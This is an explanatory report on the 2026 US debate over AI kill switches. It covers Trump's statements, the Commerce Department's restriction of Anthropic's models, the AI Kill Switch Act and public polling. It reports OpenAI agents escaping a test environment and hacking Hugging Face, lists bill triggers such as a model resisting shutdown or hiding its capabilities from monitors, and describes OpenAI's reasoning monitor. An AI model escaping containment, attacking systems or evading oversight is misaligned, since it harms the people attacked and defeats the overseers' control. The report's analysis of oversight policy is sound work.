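Trump softened toward Anthropic within a week. When he was asked on 19 June whether he saw the company or Amodei as a threat to national security, he answered, "Well, not now, but a week ago, maybe." He did not rule out using the Defense Production Act, which gives the president emergency powers over private industry. He said, "I have the power to use a lot of things," but was not sure he would have to, according to The Star's *Trump tells Axios he no longer views Anthropic as national security threat* (2026). He had been much vaguer about government power when Bartiromo asked him about safeguards.

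On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a limited group. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) put the group at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The department's letter did not mention any change for Fable 5 (Fortune, 2026). So for a few days the government let some organisations use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, while the public could not use the safer Fable 5. This makes sense if officials trusted the selected users more than the safeguards.

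The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and customers got Fable 5 back the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and said it blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. Blocked requests go to the older Opus 4.8 instead. But the classifier also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests.

Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside the testers, and computing power for research. Lutnick announced that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported. Four weeks earlier, Trump had signed an order stating that it did not make approval compulsory. OpenAI had limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small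 group of approved customers at the government's request.

The episode showed that the government could get a model withdrawn worldwide in one evening, without new chips or a new law. This worked because Anthropic controlled access and chose to comply at once. But in practice the government could not use the letter to cut off foreign customers without also cutting off American ones, let alone to stop a single agent.

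Neither Bove nor the Brennan Center nor the Harvard essay linked the restriction to Trump's April answer. Bove was more concerned with Anthropic's planned public share sale, in which investors would have to weigh the risk that the government could "turn Anthropic's models off whenever it sees fit". Anthropic still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but under a law with clear standards that applied equally to its competitors.

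## How the remark was recalled from July to December 2026

On 21 July, three months after the interview, OpenAI disclosed that two of its most advanced models had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked into another company, Hugging Face. Two days later, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the government order an AI company to shut down a model. The sponsors did not quote Trump when they announced the bill, and the main news reports on it did not mention his answer, even though he had agreed on television that there should be a kill switch.

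### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers store and share AI models. According to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026), OpenAI's agent left its test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face while trying to complete its task. The models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had not yet released. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, called the incident a "wake-up call" and expected this type of attack to become one of the most common.

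Hugging Face later counted 17,600 hacking actions by the two models between 9 and 13 July, according to *Trump Reveals If He's Looking at AI Controls* (Mitchell, 2026), an article for the conservative news site the Daily Signal. Mitchell opens by calling them "more than 17,000 cyberattacks", which is probably an exaggeration, since a single break-in can take many actions.

In April, Bartiromo had described criminals using Anthropic's model to rob banks. The July attack came from OpenAI's own agents, which the company had lost control of, and no criminal was behind it. A kill switch suits the July case better, because OpenAI wanted its agents to stop and presumably controlled the computers they ran on.

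### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the secretary of homeland security could order a shutdown, acting through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency. The process would work like this:

1. The department makes a rule that large AI companies must be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the model down altogether.
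2. A company that learns of a "covered incident" involving its model reports it within 15 days.
3. The secretary consults the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and decides whether a covered incident has occurred.
4. If one has, the secretary can order the company to take action in proportion to it, up to a full shutdown.
5. The company complies as soon as practicable, preserves the model and its records, warns users and confirms that it has obeyed. The department then checks, in person if necessary.

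The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but must obey the order in the meantime. If the secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also take the order to a federal appeals court. Defying an order could cost it up to $20 million a day.

The bill lists four kinds of covered incident. In the first, a model interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down. In the second, it hides its capabilities, intentions or past actions from a monitoring or shutdown system. In the third, it acts in a way its developer or operator did not intend and causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The fourth is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

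The bill would apply only to companies earning at least $500 million a year from AI, and only to models that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. Someone running a downloaded model at home would be exempt. Lieu seemed to accept this limit. In August, in CNBC's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), he said he wanted the bill passed in 2026 because "advanced closed-weight models", whose developers don't release the model files, were already hacking other companies.

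The bill therefore includes kill switches that differ widely in scope. Suspending one account is about as narrow as what Bartiromo asked about. Shutting down a frontier model would affect all its users, and Trump said nothing in April that amounts to support for that.

### Would it have stopped anything in 2026?

The sponsors' announcement, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), said the bill addressed the problems behind the recent attack on Hugging Face and the Commerce Department's June restriction on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It said the department had to "awkwardly use an export law" to impose the restriction. The bill's text does not clearly cover either incident.

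The bill may not cover the Hugging Face incident, because it excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI was testing its agents when they got out. Government lawyers could argue that a test is no longer structured once the agents are loose on the internet. That is probably the more sensible reading, but a company could dispute it, and the bill does not settle the matter. The text on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, so its drafters probably did not have this incident in mind.

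The June case fits even less well. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick feared that foreign intelligence services might use Anthropic's models. The models had not escaped or resisted a shutdown, and the government did not claim they had caused deaths or large losses. The secretary of homeland security would have had no covered incident to act on, and officials would still have needed the export law.

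Bartiromo's example of bank robbers might be covered, because if criminals used a rented model to steal $100 million, a lawyer could argue that its developer had not intended this. But the secretary could act only after the theft.

News reports tended to describe a wider power than the one in the bill. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) said the Department of Homeland Security could shut down models that "the government deems too dangerous". In Fortune's newsletter, *An ‘AI Kill Switch Act,’ engaged*, Nusca (2026) wrote of models that the government considers capable of "catastrophic harm". Both later listed the triggers more precisely, but their opening descriptions suggest that a dangerous model is enough, whereas the bill requires that something has already gone wrong.

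In another respect, the power is broader than the reports implied, because a loss-of-control scenario requires no minimum level of harm. A coding agent changing its own safety settings without permission could qualify even if it caused no damage. The main protection against a drastic response is that the order must be proportionate.

### Supporters and reporters leave Trump out

The sponsors' announcement quotes Lieu, Moran and five supporters but does not name Trump. One of the supporters, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, called the power to deactivate dangerous systems "a national security necessity" but did not mention that Trump had seemed to agree. The institute's president had said in April that Trump was "exactly right" about a kill switch.

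The announcement listed Chaudhry's endorsement incorrectly. Its closing list of supporting organisations left out the institute and included Chaudhry's job title, "AI and National Security Lead". BBC's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026) copied the list and so also named the job title as a supporter of the bill.

The BBC, Politico, DW and Nusca did not mention Trump's answer. Neither did Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026), which is the most surprising omission because Reuters had reported the answer in April. Its July story did cover the White House's position. An official said that Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, had been briefed on OpenAI's disclosure and was monitoring the situation.

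Reporters with a real attack and a new bill to explain did not need a three-word remark from April. The sponsors' silence is a little harder to explain. Lieu presumably had little wish to credit Trump, but Moran might have found the quotation useful with other Republicans. They may have forgotten it or decided it was too vague to help. Trump's officials had also begun to treat "kill switch" as an accusation.

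### Rubio denies there is a "magic button"

In a cable dated 16 July, a week before the bill, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats worldwide to push back against talk of a kill switch in American technology. Reuters obtained the cable. The June restriction had cut off Anthropic's foreign customers overnight, and European politicians were using it to argue that Europe should depend less on the United States. Christophe Grudler, a member of the European Parliament, said the episode showed America "holds a real 'kill-switch' over essential technologies" and was willing to use it.

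The cable said, "There is no government 'magic button,'" and argued that neither pausing narrow uses of a technology nor requiring 30 days of testing before release is a kill switch.

Some of this is fair, since restricting two models for 18 days is far from being able to turn off all American technology. But "pausing narrow uses" understates the government's order, which led Anthropic to disable both models for everyone. The cable also referred to "requiring" a testing period that the June executive order had made voluntary.

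Rubio did not strictly contradict Trump, who had said only that a switch should exist. They were also talking about different switches. Trump had answered a question about a safeguard on some agents, while Grudler was complaining about Washington's power over a whole model. But for a German bank that rents an American model, the same American switch could be both a safeguard and a threat. Edward Fishman of the Council on Foreign Relations sympathised with the safety reasons for the June restriction, but told Reuters that Trump's readiness to use tariffs and sanctions against allies made Rubio's message hard to sell.

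### Trump's later statements

On 29 July the Daily Signal asked Trump about controls on AI after the Hugging Face incident. "We're looking at controls," he said, and immediately added that America was leading China "by a lot". He said China had "virtually no controls" and that he did not want to restrict American companies so much that "we come in second". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was in the Oval Office at the time. As in April, Trump made a brief concession and then spoke at greater length about China, but this time he explained the connection, which was that controls could make America lose its lead.

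By September the argument had become much more heated. An Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for AI development to slow down. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed with Amodei.

Axios quoted part of Trump's "little gear" remark on 10 September. *'So striking': Trump's 'little robot' quip amid AI uproar alarms analyst* (Chapman, 2026) gives a fuller version. Asked about AI going rogue, Trump said it was "going to be fine" and added, "We'll always have something to stop them, right?" He then imagined using the device: "a little gear, boom. We don't like the robot." This description of a kill switch was more vivid than any he gave in April.

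The liberal commentator David Pakman found the remark frightening. He said it would be funny if Trump were talking about a robot vacuum cleaner, but that this was the president explaining how humanity would control AI that might be superhuman. He contrasted it with AI companies' requests for stronger safeguards, while allowing that the requests could be self-serving. In Trump's defence, people do build devices to stop AI agents, and Axios took him to be hinting at them. But Axios pointed out that researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them, which makes Trump's word "always" hard to defend.

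Over the next few days, Trump went from reassuring people about AI to attacking efforts to limit it. On 13 September he said that "negative forces" were predicting things that would not happen (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). He also said AI would bring "more good than bad" (Hagstrom, 2026, *Trump responds to rising AI safety concerns*). On 14 September he called the risks a "hoax" and efforts to limit the technology part of a "SICK conspiracy" (ABC News, 2026, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*). He presented himself as a sufficient safeguard, saying that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*).

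Trump's tone softened in November. Early that month he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

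| Date in 2026 | Trump's words | What he was talking about |
|---|---|---|
| 15 April | "There should be" | Government safeguards, a kill switch for some AI agents, or both |
| 29 July | "We're looking at controls" | AI controls after the Hugging Face incident |
| By 10 September | "We'll always have something to stop them" | AI going rogue |
| 14 September | "hoax"; "SICK conspiracy"; "SMART PRESIDENT" | Warnings about AI and efforts to limit it |
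| Early November | "I don't mind guardrails" | Limits that would not leave America far behind China |
| 19 November | "we oppose any form of robust regulation" | AI policy, to foreign leaders |

### Did he contradict himself?

Whether Trump seemed to reverse himself on 19 November depends on which account of his April answer one starts from. NPR reported in May that he wanted "regulations around AI", and Business Today had reported that he thought governments needed some means to control AI or shut it down. Anyone who remembered either report would have heard a reversal.

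Trump's answer in the transcript commits him to much less. Someone can want some safeguards, or a kill switch for some AI agents, and also believe that warnings of human extinction are a hoax. Opposing "robust" regulation is also consistent with the April answer, because a bank can install a switch for its own loan agent without any regulation.

The "SMART PRESIDENT" line is harder to reconcile with Trump's April remark. Read literally, it means the country needs only a clever president, and so neither a government safeguard nor a kill switch, which conflicts with every plausible meaning of "There should be". But it was a boast in capital letters, and probably not a considered view of what controls AI requires. It was also the closest Trump came to saying who should be in charge of stopping AI, which he had left open in April, and he more or less named himself.

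The "little gear" remark conflicts with his April remark in a less obvious way. Saying that there *should* be a switch implies that somebody may have to build one, or make a company build it, while saying that we will *always* have one implies that nobody has to do anything. Of all his later statements, this one sounds the most favourable to a kill switch, but it also most weakens the case for a law.

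In his April answer, Trump never said which agents he meant, who would stop them or whether a law should require it, so he could later move a long way without contradicting himself outright. His worry about China changed much less. He brought it up in April, gave it as his reason for calling off an executive order in May, and raised it again when he spoke of "controls" in July and "guardrails" in November. It would have predicted his later decisions better than the three words that made the headlines.

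### A Republican kill-switch bill fails

The clearest test of whether Trump's April answer had any influence came in September, when the Senate blocked the AI Emergency Button Act. John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, had introduced the bill, which would have required AI developers to give people a way to shut their systems down in an emergency. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026), a Newsweek article, describes its defeat. Republicans controlled the Senate, and Trump had said on television five months earlier that there should be a kill switch, but any help this gave Kennedy was not enough to pass the bill.

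Trump's statements that month are unlikely to have encouraged senators to act, but he was not the only obstacle. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported on 15 September that neither he nor Congress was rushing to respond to the industry's warnings, and described "political intransigence" in Washington generally.

The proposal closest to Bartiromo's question was the Stop Rogue AI Act, which Mike Lawler, a Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, introduced in the House. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards body, to write guidelines for tracking AI agents, verifying who built and operates them, and monitoring them in real time. People would also be able to grant an agent access to a system and later revoke it. Revoking access would stop one agent while leaving its model available to everyone else, and the person giving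 the order would usually work for the organisation whose systems were at risk. But the guidelines would not be binding, so a careless company might ignore them.

Governor Gavin Newsom of California issued an order on AI on 18 September, and the British government rejected the idea of a kill switch.

### OpenAI plans to stop its own agents

OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when the BBC asked about Lieu and Moran's bill. In June, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had told the BBC's *Newsnight* that the AI industry had "a gas pedal, but it doesn't have a brake pedal". He wanted more government policy on controlling AI development.

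OpenAI, meanwhile, overhauled its response system after the Hugging Face incident, with the goal of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", Axios reported. For now, the process still involves people. An AI monitor checks the reasoning that agents write out as they work and alerts staff if an agent appears to be doing something dangerous. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the agent's activity.

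OpenAI's rule matters most when nobody is sure whether to stop a project. Employees might hesitate to stop a valuable one on a suspicion, and the rule takes away much of that discretion. A chip that needs a licence to keep running follows the same principle, though OpenAI's version needs no new hardware. The rule will also stop some harmless work. Thirty minutes is a long time for an agent that works at machine speed, which is presumably why OpenAI wants to automate the last step.

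A government switch could hardly be as fast. Under Lieu and Moran's bill, a company would have up to 15 days to report an incident, and the secretary would have to consult two other officials before ordering anything. By then the company would probably have stopped the agent itself, or the damage would be done. The government's power would matter mainly when a company refused to act, perhaps because a shutdown would cost it a lot of money or it disagreed about the danger.

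DW objected that even this would rely on the cooperation of "profit-driven private companies". It would, since the company's own engineers would carry out the order, but a fine of $20 million a day is a strong reason to cooperate. DW also mentioned the concern that models may one day be able to bypass a kill switch. The bill has a gap here, because one of its triggers is a model interfering with an instruction to shut down, and the remedy is another such instruction. A company might still succeed the second time by turning off the servers, though that becomes harder if the model is running in many places.

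### Gates and the case against a switch

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates thought the discussion showed "how nontechnical various people are". He told NBC's Kristen Welker that AI systems could "not yet" take over computers by themselves and resist being shut down. Giella reports that Gates wanted policymakers to focus on mandatory monitoring instead.

The attack on Hugging Face counts against only one of the two parts of Gates's claim. OpenAI's agents did break into somebody else's computers, but none of the July reports suggested that OpenAI had tried to stop them and failed. The hacking went on for about four days, which suggests that it was not noticed in time. A kill switch only helps if someone knows that something is wrong, so the incident supports Gates's preference for monitoring at least as well as it supports Lieu's bill.

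A switch may still be needed, because monitoring is equally useless if nobody can act on the alarm. OpenAI's new system combines the two. The bill also doesn't depend on machines already being unstoppable. Gates said "not yet", which is compatible with preparing now. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which supports the bill, praised its sponsors for confronting the problem "before a crisis forces the question".

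The Washington Examiner published a more hostile opinion article in July, with a headline saying that a kill switch would cause doomsday rather than stop it. The article opened with an AI that has disabled air traffic control, is attacking the electricity grid and has locked its owners out of their own servers. It attributed the effort in Congress to science-fiction scenarios like this one. The timing somewhat weakened that comparison, because OpenAI had announced eight days earlier that its agents had got loose and attacked a real company, though with far less serious results.

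The worry behind the headline is sound, since a badly judged shutdown could disrupt services that depend on AI. Lieu and Moran's bill would require the secretary, when writing the rules, to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and gentler measures such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities or moving users to an earlier version. But the secretary would only have to consider these, and could still order a shutdown that did more harm than good.

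### Who decides?

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, written for the legal website Lawfare, Frazier and Lisa Klaassen (2026) argued that lawmakers' plans left open who would activate the switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified. They called the lack of clarity dangerous. Bartiromo's exchange with Trump had left much the same questions open, though she had specified "some of these AI agents" as the target.

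Lieu and Moran could reply that their bill answers all three questions. The secretary of homeland security decides, the order can cover anything from one account to a whole model, and four kinds of incident justify it. This reply is good on the first question but weaker on the other two, because the bill leaves the secretary to judge whether a model that pursues an unintended goal is a menace or merely a faulty product, and how much to switch off.

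Naming an official also does not guarantee impartiality. The secretary works for the president, and the Trump administration had already tried to blacklist Anthropic during its dispute with the Pentagon. A company could challenge the order in court, but its model would stay off while the judges considered the case. If the order could be delayed until the court ruled, it would be useless in an emergency. The bill allows a fast shutdown at the risk of a wrongful one, and Congress could reduce that risk by requiring a court to review each order within days.

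### Newsweek returns to the subject

Giella's article appeared on 19 November, the same day as Trump's remark about robust regulation. Democrats had just won both houses of Congress, and Newsweek was asking what that might mean for AI laws. Before the election, Trump had said he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority. Giella thought Trump might have to reconsider on AI, because it is one of the few subjects on which the parties sometimes agree.

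Newsweek defined a kill switch broadly as a mechanism for shutting down or disabling AI systems when they malfunction or act dangerously on their own. Its examples included an emergency shutdown and a control that cuts off an AI's internet access. The definition covers switches for anything from Bartiromo's "some of these AI agents" to a whole frontier model, so a reader comparing Trump's statements would need to check which kind of switch each one concerned. Axios's September article on kill switches had quoted the "little gear" remark without mentioning that Trump was asked about a kill switch in April.

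Giella linked the renewed interest partly to a series of outages at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and CNN. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said that officials had investigated and found no cyberattack or coordinated operation by another country. If Clayton was right, a kill switch would not have prevented the outages, and turning off AI systems that were working properly could have made matters worse.

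Congress had still not passed a kill-switch law. Any bill that fails to pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 lapses and has to be reintroduced. Democrats were preparing a large number of AI bills for that month, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), and Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) was still covering their plans on 4 December. If a bill like Lieu and Moran's reached Trump, he would have to sign or veto it as Congress wrote it, with a particular switch and a named official in charge of it.

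## What opinion polls show

No pollster appears to have asked Americans about Trump's answer to Bartiromo. The AI Policy Institute, an American polling group that favours stronger AI regulation, asked the closest question eight weeks later. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the institute reported that 86% of likely voters agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 6% disagreed. Universities, news organisations and commercial pollsters asked broader questions, mostly about safety rules, and also found large majorities in favour.

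### The off-switch question

The institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters online on 10 and 11 June. Support for the switch was nearly as high among 2024 Trump voters (84%) as among Kamala Harris voters (89%), but lower among voters under 35 (74%).

The poll's phrase "the most powerful AI systems" suggests a switch for whole frontier models, whereas Bartiromo had asked in the interview about some agents. The institute acknowledged that its question did not specify a mechanism, and listed three places where a switch could act: the chips, the model itself, or the power and network connections of a data centre. Voters could therefore agree while picturing different mechanisms, such as an engineer pulling a plug or a chip that needs a licence from the federal government.

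The 86% is probably somewhat high. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads out, and this one included no drawback, such as the disruption that UNILAD Tech had warned about. Most of the institute's policy questions made people choose between two options, each paired with the strongest objection to it. Support on those questions was lower but still high, with 78% choosing mandatory safety standards over no regulation and 65% choosing compulsory government review of the most capable models over voluntary review. The institute also recruited from panels of people who sign up to take surveys. It weighted the results by age, education, past vote and other traits, but that can't fully make up for the lack of a random sample.

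The institute finished its survey the day before the Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 from all users. The voters surveyed had not yet seen the government force a leading model offline, and some might have answered differently a week later.

### Who should be in charge

The polls give only indirect evidence of who the public would want to control a switch. When the institute asked voters whether government or companies should lead on safety standards, 62% chose government and 24% chose companies. Republicans were only slightly less likely than Democrats to choose government (61% to 67%). The institute left this result out of a chart headed with the claim that every oversight measure it tested had more than 65% support among Republicans.

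Fox News got a more even result in mid-May by letting people assign responsibility to more than one group. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 54% of registered voters thought the technology industry should have a great deal of responsibility for AI regulation, and 51% said the same of the federal government. The two polls don't really conflict, since a voter can want companies to share the work and still choose government when forced to pick one.

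Voters do not seem to trust either AI companies or Trump very much on AI. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 74% of adults in September had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In a poll that month by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, only 31% approved of how Trump was handling AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 39% trusted neither party to do a good job on AI. People who want a kill switch may therefore not want either Trump or the company that built the model to have sole control of it.

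Quinnipiac also found that 52% of respondents worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about AI agents causing harm on their own. A kill switch does more about runaway agents than about human criminals, so even strong public support for one would not mean it addresses what most people fear.

### Safety rules and the two parties

Support for AI safety rules was already high before the interview. A Gallup survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, found that 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. Only 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. In March, Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026) reported that Republicans in the poll were slightly more in favour of regulating AI than Democrats.

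Large majorities also wanted safeguards in the autumn. Quinnipiac reported that 86% of adults supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 91% thought it important for the country to establish guardrails. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 reported in *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026) that 57% of registered voters in a six-day Reuters/Ipsos poll ending on 5 October thought the Trump administration was not taking AI risks seriously enough, including a third of Republicans.

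The parties disagreed more about how serious the danger was. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that, in a poll for The Economist, Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to call the risks very serious. In *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters, most people in both parties put safety ahead of innovation.

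| Poll | Dates and people asked | View measured | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Before the interview; US adults | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly | 88% | 79% |
| Vanderbilt, reported by Axios | Released 5 March; Americans nationwide | Favour regulating AI | 56% | 61% |
| Fox News, reported by Balara | 15–18 May; 1,002 registered voters | Put protecting the public ahead of innovation | 83% | 77% |
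| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June; 1,007 likely voters | Want a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems | 88% | 83% |
| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June; 1,007 likely voters | Prefer mandatory standards to no regulation | 82% | 77% |
| *Trump and AI* | 15–16 September; 1,007 likely voters | Put safety ahead of innovation | 80% | 73% |
| Economist/YouGov, reported by YouGov | 18–21 September; Americans | Call AI's risks very serious | 53% | 29% |
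| AP-NORC, reported by Labow | 24–28 September; 2,140 adults | Think AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, reported by 商傳媒 | Ended 5 October; registered voters | Want stricter government regulation | 80% | 61% |

The widest gaps between the parties are all in the last three rows. These polls asked different questions from the earlier ones, about the size of the danger, the speed of development and *stricter* rules, which may divide the parties more at any time. The wider gaps therefore don't necessarily show that Republicans followed Trump when he called AI risks a "hoax" on 14 September. The *Trump and AI* poll began the day after that post, and 73% of Republicans still put safety first.

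The public seems to give less weight than Trump does to his usual reason for avoiding controls, that America must stay ahead of China. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government, with little difference between the parties. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). In December 2025, Fox News asked voters to choose between developing AI carefully to manage the risks and developing it rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China, and eight in ten chose the careful approach (Balara, 2025).

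Trump could fairly reply that nobody in these polls had to accept an actual Chinese lead. People who say they would accept slower progress may feel differently if a Chinese model overtook the American ones.

### How wording changes the answer

Public support for banning advanced AI varies with the alternative offered. In September, Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported that two-thirds of voters supported a bill to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. But in the AI Policy Institute's June survey, only 21% chose a ban on more powerful systems over mandatory standards. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose the ban, which the institute described as lasting until research proved such systems safe.

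In a Quinnipiac poll that offered four options on the pace of AI development, 47% wanted to slow down and 30% wanted to stop work on powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Supporters of a ban and opponents who prefer something milder could each accurately cite a large majority for their position.

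The answer options a poll offers also affect Trump's ratings. Ortutay and Sanders reported that 67% disapproved of his handling of AI in the AP-NORC poll, against 52% in the *Trump and AI* poll earlier that month. Most of the gap probably arises because the *Trump and AI* poll offered a "not sure" option, which 29% of voters chose. Among Republicans, 42% were not sure and 40% approved.

### The 81% who wanted "AI safety" candidates

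Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Giella that his group's polling "right before the election" showed 81% of voters wanted candidates who support AI safety. He then called on Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch Act. Newsweek did not print the question, dates or sample size, and searches turned up no published version of the poll.

The 81% figure is believable. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio*, reported similar enthusiasm a few days before the election. The AI Policy Institute's undated release *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* also reports 81%, but for a different question, as the share of voters in closely fought House districts who preferred regulatory guardrails to no regulation.

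The 81% figure is very weak evidence of public opinion on a kill switch, because hardly anyone is against "AI safety". The phrase could cover protecting children from chatbots, testing models before release, preventing job losses or shutting down a rogue agent. A voter who wants to protect children from chatbots but thinks a government off switch is dangerous would still belong in the 81%. Bill Gates, who wants mandatory monitoring but thinks the kill-switch discussion is misguided, might also belong in it.

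Voters who say they want such a candidate also may not switch parties over AI or rank it above the economy. The Alliance supports the bill, so it has a reason to word the question to produce a high number, and to publicise the result if it gets one. Without the wording, nobody can tell whether the question was slanted. A fairer poll would describe the shutdown power in the bill, give the best argument on each side, and then ask whether people support it.

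### Did opinion change after April?

The Quinnipiac University Poll provides the best comparison because it asked the same question before and after the interview. For *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it interviewed 1,397 randomly selected adults by phone between 19 and 23 March, and 55% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. By late September the figure was 53%, a difference small enough to be chance.

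The share expecting AI to do more harm than good rose 11 points from 44% in April 2025, in the year before Anthropic announced Mythos and Bartiromo interviewed Trump. It then barely changed through the interview, the Hugging Face incident and the public warnings from AI company leaders in September. However, the question is about daily life rather than disasters, so people could have become more worried about rogue agents without changing their answer.

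Most of the public already wanted more AI regulation before Trump backed a kill switch. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 74% said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% in April 2025. Figures from different pollsters are harder to compare. The Quinnipiac poll found that 65% opposed an AI data centre in their community. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), at the University of Pennsylvania, surveyed 1,330 citizens between 17 February and 20 March and found that only 49% opposed new data centres in their area, while 30% were neutral. That 16-point gap between two polls taken at about the same time is a good reason not to compare one organisation's March figure with another's in May.

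*Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026) reports that 39% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos poll ending on 20 September thought AI was having a negative effect on society. That was up from 36% in August and the highest since Reuters/Ipsos began asking the question in March. A three-point rise could be chance. If it was real, Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and the industry's calls for a slowdown are much more likely causes than Trump's three-word remark in April.

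Much of the support for safeguards predates the Hugging Face incident, so the incident cannot explain it either. In Fox News's May poll, 77% of voters called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. On 20 July, the day before OpenAI disclosed the incident, *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported strong support in both parties for a federal AI agency and a government-designed safety test.

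A Fox News poll of 1,001 voters from 17 to 20 April found that 51% thought Democrats would handle AI better and 46% Republicans, a gap within the margin of error (Fox News, 2026). There was no matching poll from just before Trump's interview aired, so the result can't show whether it helped or hurt him. Even with a well-timed poll, it would have been hard to isolate the effect of his answer, because he gave it only eight days after the Mythos announcement, in an interview that made news mainly for Iran and Powell. A pollster could still measure the effect by telling a random half of the sample what Trump said and then asking everyone about a kill switch.

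Some polling suggests that the answer did little for Trump's reputation on AI safety. In the *Trump and AI* poll, 55% of voters thought he cared most about innovation in AI and 13% thought he cared most about safety. Even among Republicans, only 28% said safety. The "hoax" post may have lowered the safety figures.
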